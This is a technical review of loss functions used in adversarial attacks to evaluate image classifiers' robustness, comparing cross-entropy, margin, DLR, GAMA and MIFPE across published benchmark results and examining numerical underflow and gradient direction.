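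The experiment does not include two 50-step runs on the same loss from different random starts. That comparison would show whether the second attempt needs a different loss. Gowal and colleagues' results suggest that it does, since restarts on one loss soon stopped helping on similar models.

The order of the losses also matters, since starting with the margin loss and finishing with cross-entropy is slightly worse than two separate runs. This may be because cross-entropy pushes towards several wrong classes, which is most useful early on, when the attacker doesn't yet know which one the attack can reach. Starting with the margin loss and finishing with DLR gave robust accuracy within 0.06 points of the margin loss alone, presumably because the two losses are so similar.

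Antoniou and colleagues argue that GAMA may also owe its strength to the change of loss, since its extra term starts with 50 times the weight of the margin and disappears after a quarter of the steps. With GAMA's own step sizes, switching from cross-entropy to the margin and then to DLR gave robust accuracies 0.13 points lower than GAMA's on average, though a single model accounts for more than half of that difference. GAMA's specially designed term thus had no clear advantage over three ordinary losses used in turn.

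### When the two terms of the margin conflict

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason for changing the loss. The margin's gradient has two terms, ∇z_max and −∇z_y, which for some pixels point in opposite directions and partly cancel. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates and sends the attack in a poor direction.

Their measure, the gradient imbalance ratio (GIR), uses only the pixels where the two terms have opposite signs. It splits these into those where ∇z_max is larger in size and those where −∇z_y is larger. It then adds up the absolute values of the margin's derivatives in each group:

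GIR = max(r_1/r_2, r_2/r_1)

Here r_1 and r_2 are the two totals. Suppose the terms are 3 and −1 at one pixel, 1 and −4 at a second, and 2 and 1 at a third. The third pixel doesn't count because its two terms have the same sign. The margin's derivatives at the other two pixels are 2 and −3, so the GIR is 1.5.

The margin's two gradient terms can partly cancel and still give the attack the right direction. If brightening a pixel lowers the true class's logit by 3 and the leading rival's by 1, the rival gains 2 relative to the true class, so the attack should brighten the pixel. On a linear two-class model, the margin's gradient gives the best direction whatever the GIR. A dominant term causes trouble only when the logits are nonlinear and the direction that looks best locally leads the attack to a point where it gets stuck. In Ma and colleagues' example, the true class's logit falls quickly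 to the right, so the attack moves right and ends at a point the model still classifies correctly, while the adversarial example lies to the left. They also warn that GIR does not measure robustness or predict how much an attack will overestimate it.

Their Margin Decomposition attack (MD) spends the first 20 of 100 steps on one term alone, alternating between z_max and −z_y from one restart to the next. The other 80 steps maximise the full margin. On three models trained with variants of adversarial training, they compared MD with 40-step PGD and with 100 restarts of 400-step PGD:

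| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 runs of 400 steps | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Interp | 72.48% | 70.70% | 45.07% |
| FeaScatter | 68.64% | 64.10% | 42.16% |
| Sense | 59.86% | 56.00% | 39.91% |

The many-restart PGD attack used 40,000 gradients per image and still left robust accuracies 16 to 26 points higher than MD did, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. Step size might explain it, because MD starts each stage with steps of 2ε, or 16/255, and gradually shrinks them, while the PGD attack used steps of 2/255 throughout. Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps clearly strengthened MD on these models.

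A test of the stage order also suggests that separating the terms first is not the whole explanation. On Adv-Interp, maximising the full margin first and the single terms afterwards left about 47.1% accuracy, only 2 points higher than with the proper order and still about 26 points below ordinary PGD.

The loss does matter, though. With 20 steps of the same size, maximising z_max alone beat the full margin on the strongly imbalanced models, but not on a model with ordinary adversarial training. Ma and colleagues also used MD's losses in SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, without changing the number of iterations or samples. On 1,000 images, SPSA's success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on Adv-Interp, from 28.2% to 45.6% on FeaScatter and from 37.9% to 48.8% on Sense.

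Label smoothing, a training method that divides some of the target probability equally among the wrong classes, seems to be one cause of the imbalance. Ma and colleagues trained the same network with and without it. Under PGD, label smoothing raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under MD, the accuracy barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the extra robustness measured with PGD was not real.

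Trying every target removes most of MD's advantage. On Adv-Interp, targeted APGD with DLR reduced accuracy to 37.53%, and a version of MD that also tries every target reduced it to 37.54%. The multi-target version of MD was stronger on 12 of 17 defended models, but by more than one percentage point on only two. Both attacks use about 1,000 steps per image.

Antoniou and colleagues suspect that MD, like GAMA, benefits mainly from switching losses. Their three-loss sequence, run with MD's step sizes, beat MD by 0.12 points on average. But the 15 models they tested include none of the six on which MD beat the best single attack by more than 2 points in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the comparison provides little evidence about strongly imbalanced models.

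### Searching for a loss automatically

People designed all of these losses by hand. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) introduces AutoLoss-AR, which it presents as the first method to search for attack losses automatically. The method looks for losses that reduce the gap between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured with the substitute loss. It produced five losses with short, readable formulas, which an attacker can use in PGD like any other loss without repeating the search.

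Other methods combine attacks or losses automatically. Antoniou and colleagues describe Composite Adversarial Attack as a search for the best sequence of existing attacks, and they suspect that its strength comes largely from brute force. MOS-Attack, published in 2025, optimises several losses at once as separate objectives.

Automatic search makes it harder to tell whether an attack improved because of a better loss or because of extra attempts. If a search tries hundreds of formulas on one model and keeps the best, that formula may suit only that model. A fair test fixes the formula first, then compares it with standard losses on new models, using the same number of gradient computations for each loss.

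### One untargeted run against many targeted ones

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (presented in April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity ask whether a single untargeted run can match a series of targeted ones. Their simplest attack, Variant A, takes its initial gradient from cross-entropy and then runs APGD on the untargeted DLR loss. They describe the initial phase as computing only one gradient (averaged over several passes if the model is random), so cross-entropy determines little more than the first step.

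Variant A+ adds a few steps that push the image away from the class ranked tenth. These steps maximise the negative of the targeted DLR loss, which raises the true class relative to the tenth. When the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most images, the attack switches to the untargeted DLR loss.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested the attacks in 12 settings across four datasets. On one CIFAR-10 model, the results were:

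| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Variant B: DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Variant A: cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Averaged over all 12 settings, robust accuracy was 0.93 points higher under untargeted DLR than under targeted APGD. Variant A reduced this gap to 0.33 points and Variant A+ to 0.15. The largest remaining gap was 0.70 points, on SVHN. In the eight settings where Variant A+ used a single run, it took between an eighth and a fifth of the time of targeted APGD. In the other four, it used five restarts and took more than half the time.

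Variant A and plain DLR use almost the same number of gradients, so the gain can't come from a larger budget, but it could come from extra attempts within that budget. Cross-entropy is always positive, while the untargeted DLR loss is never positive as long as the model classifies the input correctly. If the code compares later DLR values with the initial cross-entropy value, the starting point may remain the point with the highest recorded loss until the model misclassifies the input. APGD resumes from that point whenever it halves its step size, so it would return to the start each time, much like a restart with smaller steps. Resetting the highest recorded loss when the DLR phase begins would test this.

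## Experiments that change only the scale or the precision

Multiplying a model's logits by a positive number changes none of its decisions, and storing its numbers with more digits changes almost none. If an attack finds more adversarial examples after such a change, the attack has improved and the model has not become weaker. Researchers have used these changes to find out why cross-entropy attacks fail. The cause is clearly numerical on one well-known CIFAR-10 model, but on a more typical model the evidence favours the direction of the gradient over rounding errors.

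### Dividing the logits of one model

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model called neural level sets, which Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Yu and Xu later measured logit gaps in the thousands on the same model. Croce and Hein divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and for each divisor ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, with ε = 0.031. They recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries that were exactly zero. With the original logits, almost every entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

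Dividing a gap of 5,000 by 10, 100 or 1,000 reduces it to 500, 50 or 5. In single precision, the whole gradient underflows to zero when the gap exceeds about 103, and the true-class term is lost when it exceeds about 17. Dividing by 10 should therefore leave the gradient at zero, dividing by 100 should give a nonzero gradient without the true-class term, and dividing by 1,000 should give a usable gradient.

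Croce and Hein also attacked the model on the full test set without changing its logits:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD and APGD with cross-entropy, seven versions | 78.94% each |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 47.99% |
| PGD with the margin loss, six versions | 40.21% to 42.30% |
| FAB, targeted | 40.73% |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% |

The seven cross-entropy attacks differed in step size, momentum and schedule, yet all left exactly the same accuracy. This would be expected if the gradient is zero on the surviving images, because changing the step size doesn't help when there is no direction to step in. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy 31 points further, a classic sign of gradient masking. Croce and Hein's FAB, which works equally well at any scale, came within about half a point of AutoAttack.

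Yu and Xu repaired the attack on the same model by replacing the usual loss with MIFPE, which divides the logits by their current gap:

| Attack | Usual loss | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|
| One step, cross-entropy | 79.83% | 49.76% |
| PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy | 79.79% | 40.06% |
| APGD, 100 steps, DLR | 45.90% | 40.49% |

Increasing the attack from 1 step to 100 with ordinary cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy by only 0.04 points, while a single step with MIFPE left it 30 points lower than all 100 ordinary steps did. The paper's caption names the TRADES model, but the numbers match those reported elsewhere in the paper for neural level sets.

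Underflow explains nearly all of the failure. With logits thousands of units apart, cross-entropy in exact arithmetic would give almost all the weight to the leading wrong class, so PGD would follow nearly the same path as with the margin loss. Robust accuracy under the margin loss was about 40%, and the other 39 points of apparent robustness came from gradients too small for the computer to store.

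Rescaling the logits doesn't change the DLR loss, but across Croce and Hein's six versions of PGD it left robust accuracy anywhere from 44.45% to 57.45%, depending on the step size. A loss can therefore lead the search in a poor direction even when scale doesn't affect it.

### What a drop in accuracy proves

Scaling a model's logits does not change its adversarial examples. If an attack on the divided logits finds an image that the scaled model misclassifies, the original model misclassifies it too, as running the original on that image confirms. The lower of the two measured accuracies is therefore the better estimate for both versions, regardless of why the first attack failed.

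The same reasoning applies when the loss changes but the model doesn't. On neural level sets, cross-entropy attacks left 78.94% of the test images correctly classified, while the best version of PGD with the margin loss left 40.21%. At least 38.73% of the images therefore had adversarial examples that every cross-entropy attack missed.

If rescaling does not lower the accuracy, the result is inconclusive, because cross-entropy can fail at every scale, as it does on Robey and colleagues' two-input classifier. Even if an attack succeeds at one scale, the remaining images may still be vulnerable, since the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

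A drop in accuracy after rescaling also doesn't identify the cause, because rescaling changes both the size and the direction of the gradient. For neural level sets, the share of zeros in the gradient does identify it, because different class weights can reverse the sign of a derivative but can't plausibly make almost every derivative exactly zero. When most of the gradient is nonzero, an experiment needs to vary the precision as well as the scale.

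### Rescaling more typical models

Scale can matter even when a model's logits are not extreme. Xu and colleagues multiplied the logits of a model trained with TRADES by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy changed markedly, while accuracy under their own angle-based attack stayed stable. At the top of this range, a logit gap of 5 becomes 5,000 and the gradient underflows. At the bottom, the gap becomes 0.005, so the exponentials are all close to 1 and the attack pushes towards every wrong class almost equally.

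Attacks on some defended models need larger logits, which underflow can't explain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a defence that gives some training images more weight than others. The paper's attack multiplies the logits by 10 before the softmax, a factor chosen by searching over possible values. This makes every gap between logits ten times as large, which brings underflow closer.

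The paper explains the benefit with an earlier plot in which a larger α leaves fewer zeros in the gradient. This appears to be Croce and Hein's plot for neural level sets, where α divides the logits instead of multiplying them. The plot therefore supports making the logits smaller, whereas the attack makes them larger. Another remark in the paper explains the benefit better. It notes that a factor below 1 makes the probabilities more uniform, while a large factor concentrates them on the highest logit. Multiplying by 10 similarly shifts the attack's effort towards the leading wrong class.

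This account also fits the results of Schwinn and colleagues, who strengthened an attack by enlarging tiny logits, and of Gupta and Ajanthan, who weakened one by shrinking ordinary logits.

### Holding the scaled gap fixed

Yu and Xu tested the effect of scale more systematically. They ran MIFPE for 100 steps on a TRADES model in half precision, with the scaled gap T set to values from about 0.1 to 100. For each T they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of pixel values that the attack left unchanged.

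Once T reached the underflow threshold for half precision, about 16.6, the attack left the images unchanged, so robust accuracy equalled accuracy on unaltered images. Below the threshold, the two curves moved together. Both were lowest near T = 1 and rose again as T approached zero.

Yu and Xu then compared half, single and double precision. The attack failed at a different threshold in each format, as expected from the range of numbers each can store, but the three curves otherwise had a similar shape. Accuracy under ordinary PGD, without rescaling, was nearly the same in all three formats. They concluded that higher precision delays underflow but does not solve the wider problem, and that it requires too much computation to be practical.

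The choice of loss matters much less on this model than on neural level sets. With the same momentum and step sizes, robust accuracy was 55.21% under cross-entropy, 53.94% under the margin loss and 53.22% under MIFPE. The dispute over why T should be near 1 therefore concerns a gap of about two percentage points between cross-entropy and MIFPE.

### Rounding errors or class weights

Yu and Xu attribute the best value of T to rounding, because the relative error in their two-class calculation is also lowest near T = 1. But they accept that floating-point errors are not the only reason attacks fail.

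But T also changes the class weights, and it would do so on a computer with unlimited precision. Yu illustrates the later theory with ten logits in which the true class has 3.8, the leading wrong class has 3.6 and the next has 2.5. Suppose the true class starts at 7.2 and the attack brings it down to 3.8 while the other logits stay the same. The gap falls from 3.6 to 0.2, and the share of the weight on the leading wrong class changes as follows:

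| T | Weight at a gap of 3.6 | Weight at a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

With T = 0.1, the attack is still pushing towards many classes when one of them is about to overtake the true class. With T = 10, it concentrates on one class almost from the start, before it is clear whether that class is within reach. With T = 1, it pushes towards many classes at first and concentrates on one by the end. Antoniou and colleagues found that a similar sequence, cross-entropy followed by the margin loss, worked better than either loss alone. Class weights could therefore make a value of T near 1 work best, even without any rounding.

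Comparing the three formats helps to separate the explanations. In Yu's theory, the best T is the same in every format, so a minimum near 1 in all three is compatible with it. But the penalty for a bad T should shrink in double precision, because the theory's error bound is about four trillion times smaller there than in half precision. If rounding caused the loss of strength at T = 0.1, the double-precision curve should be almost flat below the underflow threshold. Instead, it has much the same shape as the half-precision curve. That is the expected result if the class weights are responsible, because they hardly depend on the format.

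The result for ordinary PGD supports the same conclusion. Moving from half to double precision removes almost all of the rounding error, yet cross-entropy performed about as badly as before. Yu and Xu list this among their surprising findings, but it is what one would expect if rounding was not the main cause.

Rounding also can't easily explain MIFPE's lead over the margin loss, since the margin loss has no probabilities to round. On the TRADES model, MIFPE left robust accuracy 0.72 points lower than the margin loss did. The obvious remaining difference is that MIFPE gives some weight to wrong classes other than the highest-scoring one.

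Yu and Xu's other evidence is that the true class's lead stalled just above zero under cross-entropy but crossed zero under MIFPE. They selected images on which only MIFPE succeeded, so the lead had to end on opposite sides of zero under the two losses. The stall is informative, but a poor direction can also cause a stall, as in Robey and colleagues' classifier.

They attribute the stall to relative error that grows as T approaches zero, which they take to describe an image close to the boundary. In their error calculation, however, the logits stay fixed and T falls because the scale factor c falls, which shrinks the whole gradient. In an ordinary cross-entropy attack, c is always 1 and the gap shrinks because the image is approaching the boundary. With two classes, the coefficient 1 − p_y then grows towards one half, where the computer can store it accurately. Rounding in the loss should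 therefore do less harm near the boundary.

Replacing T = 1 with the value that minimises the theoretical error does not settle which explanation is right. In Yu's experiments, this change lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points on the CIFAR-10 models tested in the l-infinity ball and made no difference on the TRADES model. On two ImageNet models, it weakened the attack by 0.02 and 0.08 points. In many cases, such a small change in T barely alters the class weights, so both explanations predict a small effect.

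Class weights explain the results below the underflow threshold better than rounding does. A direct test would run the attack in double precision and compute the weighted average of the differences ∇(z_i − z_y) without the factor that makes the gradient small. Changing only the weights would then show how much of MIFPE's advantage comes from direction. Using the same weights in half precision would show how much rounding adds.

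### Varying how many logits take part

To test whether the lower-ranked logits matter, Yu and Xu chose the scale so that the exponentials of all but the n highest logits underflowed to zero, which removed those classes from the gradient. They ran 100 steps of this attack on the TRADES model in single precision, with n from 3 to 10. The attack grew stronger as n increased, though the results spanned only about one percentage point. They concluded that the margin and DLR losses weaken an attack by discarding logits.

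This experiment changes the scale along with the number of logits kept. To keep only three, the attack must multiply all the logits by a factor large enough to put the fourth about 103 below the first. To keep nine, only the tenth must be that far below the first, so the factor is smaller. With Yu's example logits, the factor is about 49 for three logits and 17.5 for nine.

At either scale, the added logits carry almost no weight. With nine logits included, the second-ranked wrong class has about 4 × 10⁻⁹ times the weight of the leading one, and the classes below it have far less. The added logits can affect a sign step only at pixels where the gradients of the top two logits almost exactly cancel, so a class can have a nonzero coefficient and still make no practical difference to the attack.

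The smaller scale may explain the improvement. If the true class in the same example has a logit of 7.2, keeping three logits raises the gap from 3.6 to about 68, and keeping nine raises it to about 40. Both gaps are above 17, so the true-class term is missing in both runs, but the run with the smaller factor recovers the term sooner as the attack closes the gap. A better test would hold the scale at a moderate value and explicitly remove classes from the softmax.

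### Loss values and robustness

Rescaling also changes the value of cross-entropy. With two classes, the loss is 0.31 when the correct class's logit leads by 1. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the loss to about 0.00005 without changing the model's robustness. The losses an attack reaches on different models therefore aren't directly comparable.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, compared loss values across different models instead of rescaling one model. The models were small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. Two were adversarially trained, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps on 3,000 images that each model had initially classified correctly.

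After the last step of the attacks with ε = 0.1, the two models' average cross-entropy values were 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies at ε = 0.1 were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%, but at ε = 0.2 they were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule compares the losses at ε = 0.1 with the accuracies at ε = 0.2 and concludes that the average loss does not reliably show how robust a model is. The experiment shows that the loss under a small perturbation can fail to predict robustness to a larger one, but not that two models can have similar losses and very different robustness under the same attack.

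Durgule found that the number of steps before the first error separated the models more clearly than the average loss did. Most of the clean-trained model's errors came at the first step, while the model trained with ε = 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. The step count depends only on the model's decisions, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it for a given sequence of altered images.

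## Comparisons across many defended models

Almost any attack loss can look good when tested on a single model. On the neural level sets model, cross-entropy left robust accuracy about 39 points too high, while on the TRADES model it trailed MIFPE by only two points. Comparisons across dozens of models show how common each case is. They can still mislead, because a few extreme models may dominate an average and because papers often introduce a new loss together with extra restarts, extra targets or a different step-size schedule. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a difference of 0.01 percentage points is one image.

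### Forty-three models in 2020

Croce and Hein ran the first large comparison, on 43 models trained to resist l-infinity attacks. Every attack had 100 steps and five random starts. They tried six versions of PGD for each loss (three step sizes, with and without momentum) as well as APGD. The average robust accuracies were:

| Loss | Best single version of PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
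| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Under APGD, cross-entropy is on average 5.47 points weaker than DLR across 43 models. Ten models account for this entire gap. On the other 33, cross-entropy is stronger by about a third of a point on average, and it beats DLR on at least 19 of the 43. The largest difference is on a network by Pang and colleagues with no adversarial training, where accuracy under attack is 85.58% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. That network alone adds two points to the average gap.

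DLR's lead over the margin loss similarly comes from five CIFAR-10 models: the FeaScatter, Adv-Interp and Sense models that Ma and colleagues later examined, and two trained with bilateral adversarial training. DLR reduced accuracy on these models by 3 to 27 points more than the margin loss did. On the other 38 models, the margin loss did better by about 0.6 points on average.

Croce and Hein preferred DLR for its stability. When they compared the best result for each loss over all seven attacks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. This is a sound reason to choose DLR for a test that must work on unknown defences without tuning, but it doesn't make DLR the stronger loss on a typical model.

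The choice of loss hardly mattered for the six models trained against l2 attacks. APGD with cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy on four of them, and the accuracies under the three losses never differed by more than 0.8 points. However, none of the six models' published robustness figures was badly overstated. AutoAttack lowered them by at most 6.8 points, compared with more than 30 for several of the l-infinity models. The comparison therefore can't show how the losses would rank on an l2 defence that masks its gradients.

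### Separating the loss from restarts and targets

The same experiments show how much of an attack's strength comes from the loss and how much from repeating the search. For cross-entropy, Croce and Hein report both a single APGD run and the best of five. For DLR, they report five untargeted runs and nine targeted ones. Four CIFAR-10 models behave very differently:

| Model | Cross-entropy, one run | Cross-entropy, five runs | DLR, five runs | Targeted DLR, nine runs | AutoAttack |
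|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 89.48% | 85.58% | 0.49% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Zhang and Wang (FeaScatter) | 64.42% | 62.03% | 48.96% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Ding and colleagues (MMA training) | 50.12% | 49.36% | 50.26% | 41.74% | 41.44% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.28% | 44.04% |

Changing the loss accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy on Pang and colleagues' network. On the MMA model, changing from cross-entropy to DLR makes the attack slightly weaker, but targeting each wrong class lowers accuracy by 8.5 points. On Zhang and Wang's model, four extra starts lower accuracy by 2.4 points, changing the loss lowers it by 13.1, and adding targets lowers it by another 11.7. The share credited to each change depends on their order, and Croce and Hein did not test the other order by running cross-entropy with targets.

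Targeted DLR lowers robust accuracy more than untargeted DLR does, and the difference is too large to come only from using nine runs instead of five. On 25 CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8/255, going from one cross-entropy run to five lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.30 points. On 24 of these models, which have results for both forms of DLR, going from five untargeted runs to nine targeted runs lowered robust accuracy by a median of 2.75 points.

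The results differ on MNIST, where nine targeted DLR runs beat five untargeted ones on only two of the nine models. Extra starts for the cross-entropy attack often lowered robust accuracy by more than a percentage point, for example from 90.57% to 89.40% on Mądry and colleagues' model. This agrees with Gowal and colleagues' finding that the number of starting points matters more on MNIST than the choice of target. Even the gradient-free Square Attack beat the single cross-entropy run and the targeted DLR runs on almost every MNIST model.

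The step size can also decide whether a better loss helps. On the first of the two models from bilateral adversarial training, PGD without momentum gave these robust accuracies:

| Loss | Steps of ε/10 | Steps of ε/4 | Steps of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.92% | 60.61% | 54.96% |
| Margin | 59.93% | 58.42% | 52.56% |
| DLR | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% |

With the smallest steps, DLR is only half a point better than cross-entropy and worse than the margin. With the largest, it is nearly 17 points better than cross-entropy. A researcher who tested only one step size could therefore conclude either that DLR was essential on this model or that it made no difference. Croce and Hein suggest that when such large steps work best, the defence has distorted the loss surface and PGD succeeds as a kind of informed random search.

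### MIFPE on forty models

Yu and Xu compared losses on 40 models: 19 for CIFAR-10 and 14 for other datasets under l-infinity attacks, and 7 for CIFAR-10 under l2 attacks. Each attack had 100 steps, with momentum and a step size that fell steadily from 2ε to zero. They also ran GAMA, which adds a fading term to the probability margin, for 100 steps. As a reference, they took the lowest accuracy on RobustBench, which came from ensembles using at least 4,900 steps. Some of the CIFAR-10 results under l-infinity attacks were:

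| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | GAMA | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits, largest network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 66.08% | 65.96% | 65.87% |
| Misclassification-aware | 61.60% | 58.03% | 58.73% | 57.20% | 56.88% | 56.29% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 54.37% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| Robustness library | 51.56% | 52.07% | 52.81% | 50.04% | 49.84% | 49.25% |
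| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.30% | 45.19% | 44.83% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.71% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 79.69% | 40.06% | 39.77% |

MIFPE beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 40 models. Over the 19 CIFAR-10 models, its median lead was 2.6 points over cross-entropy and 0.8 over the margin loss, and its median distance from the lowest known accuracy was 0.2 points. Apart from neural level sets, its largest gain over cross-entropy was 7.6 points, on hypersphere embedding. That model's logit gaps are all below about 0.8, so underflow can't explain the gain. With gaps this small, the cross-entropy gradient weights the wrong classes almost equally. The margin loss ignores the lower-ranked classes, and it recovers 6.1 of the 7.6 points.

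A single run is still far from enough on MNIST. On three of the seven MNIST models, MIFPE left accuracy 3.4 to 3.9 points above the lowest known value, and the other losses did no better.

The changes Yu and Xu made to plain PGD's search matter much less than the loss. On one model, momentum and the step-size schedule together lowered robust accuracy by 0.20 to 0.29 points, depending on the loss, while switching from cross-entropy to MIFPE lowered it by 2 points. The caption for this experiment names neural level sets, but the numbers match the TRADES row of the main comparison. The caption of the table that adds MIFPE to existing attacks has the opposite mistake, so the two captions seem to have been swapped.

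GAMA comes close to MIFPE on most of the CIFAR-10 models, with a median difference of 0.14 points. Yu and Xu claim that MIFPE leads by more than 0.1 points on every model, but in several rows the lead is only 0.04 to 0.09. A lead of 14 images in 10,000 means little on one model but is more convincing when it recurs on nearly all of them. On neural level sets, GAMA fails as badly as cross-entropy because its loss also depends on probabilities, whose gradients underflow there.

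The GAMA results for l2 attacks look like a configuration error and provide no useful evidence about the loss. On all seven models, GAMA left accuracy 4.6 to 8.5 points higher than ordinary cross-entropy did, although under l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 it beat cross-entropy on every model except neural level sets. The table's lowest known accuracy for one ImageNet network, 18.95%, is also suspect, because no listed attack got below 25.40% on it. The 18.95% figure also appears a few rows higher, for a CIFAR-100 model, and was probably copied from there.

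### Where cross-entropy beats the margin

On 14 of the 40 models, cross-entropy beat both the margin and DLR. Five of these are MNIST models and four are l2 models. The others include the Robustness library model, YOPO and fast adversarial training, all three on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy led the margin by 0.06 to 0.97 points, and on YOPO it led DLR by 1.5 points.

Croce and Hein attacked the three CIFAR-10 models (the Robustness library model, a YOPO model and the fast-adversarial-training model) with a different optimiser and five starts, and cross-entropy again did at least as well as the margin loss on all three. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular step-size schedule.

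Yu and Xu attribute it to the logits that the margin and DLR discard. Their figures fit this explanation well. Of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, these three are also where MIFPE has its largest leads over the margin, at 1.8 to 2.2 points. Cross-entropy and MIFPE both push towards several wrong classes, and both do relatively well on these models, which suggests that the wrong class with the highest logit is often not the easiest to reach there.

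Targeted attacks can also reach those classes. On the same three models in Croce and Hein's tests, nine targeted DLR runs left accuracy 2.5 to 3.4 points lower than five untargeted DLR runs did, and also lower than cross-entropy did. On these models, cross-entropy therefore has an advantage only over other single-direction searches, and an attacker with enough time to try every target doesn't need it.

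### T-MIFPE and a change of schedule

Yu's later comparison covers 30 models and adds T-MIFPE, which replaces MIFPE's fixed scaled gap with a calculated one. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity attacks, the median improvement is about 0.03 percentage points, or three images.

T-MIFPE trails GAMA on two of the three CIFAR-100 models and on both ImageNet models, by 0.14 to 0.36 points. In the 2023 comparison, MIFPE had been ahead of GAMA on all four. GAMA did not improve between the two. Its figures are identical to the last digit, as are those for cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on every shared model, although the step size now follows a cosine curve instead of a straight line. Those columns were probably carried over from the earlier table. Only MIFPE's figures changed:

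| Model | MIFPE, 2023 | MIFPE, 2025 | T-MIFPE, 2025 | GAMA, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Progressive Hardening | 24.91% | 25.24% | 25.16% | 24.97% |
| CIFAR-100, Overfitting | 19.16% | 19.40% | 19.34% | 19.20% |
| ImageNet, Robustness library | 29.60% | 30.06% | 30.08% | 29.72% |
| ImageNet, Transfer Better | 25.40% | 25.64% | 25.72% | 25.56% |

MIFPE became weaker by 0.24 to 0.46 points, probably because of the new schedule. Recalculating the scale recovered at most 0.08 of this. The comparison thus gives no firm ranking of T-MIFPE and GAMA, and it shows that a routine change in the step-size schedule can outweigh the difference between two versions of a loss. (The suspect value of 18.95% for the ImageNet network appears in this table too.)

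Results on a CIFAR-10 network trained with Ding and colleagues' MMA method confirm that changing only the loss has limits. All six single-run attacks left accuracy between 47.05% and 48.69%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. Croce and Hein's test of another MMA network suggests that the gap of at least seven points comes from targeting specific wrong classes.

### Leading models in 2024

Xie and colleagues tested models that had already done well under AutoAttack. They took the top 10 models for CIFAR-10, the top 8 for CIFAR-100 and the top 11 for ImageNet from RobustBench. These included vision transformers and modern convolutional networks as well as the older residual networks. Averaging their results over the models in each group gives:

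| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.55% | 41.14% | 56.66% |
| PGD, DLR | 68.64% | 38.36% | 56.25% |
| PGD, margin | 68.58% | 38.21% | 55.63% |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.26% | 37.74% | 54.28% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 67.67% | 37.12% | 54.22% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.65% | 37.14% | 53.85% |
| Margin Decomposition | 67.60% | 37.05% | 53.93% |
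| Probability Margin Attack | 67.48% | 36.98% | 53.66% |
| AutoAttack | 67.40% | 36.82% | 53.54% |

All the attacks except AutoAttack used 100 steps. One of the margin loss results, 67.87% on a CIFAR-10 model, may be a misprint for 66.87%, since the same loss gave 66.82% with APGD. If so, the margin loss's CIFAR-10 average should be 0.1 points lower.

Cross-entropy is again the weakest loss on average, by about two points on CIFAR-10 and nearly three on CIFAR-100. The gaps are smaller than in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison because these models come from the top of a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, which excludes defences that only seem robust against weak attacks. Some of the defences in the 2020 comparison failed badly for that reason.

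On ImageNet, cross-entropy beat DLR on 8 of the 11 models, by up to 0.75 points. DLR has the better average because of one model, labelled "Mixing", on which cross-entropy left 67.55% accuracy and DLR left 61.05%. Without that model, cross-entropy's average would be 0.2 points better than DLR's, and the margin loss's would be about 0.35 points better than cross-entropy's. DLR's emphasis on only three of the 1,000 classes may partly explain its weaker results on most models.

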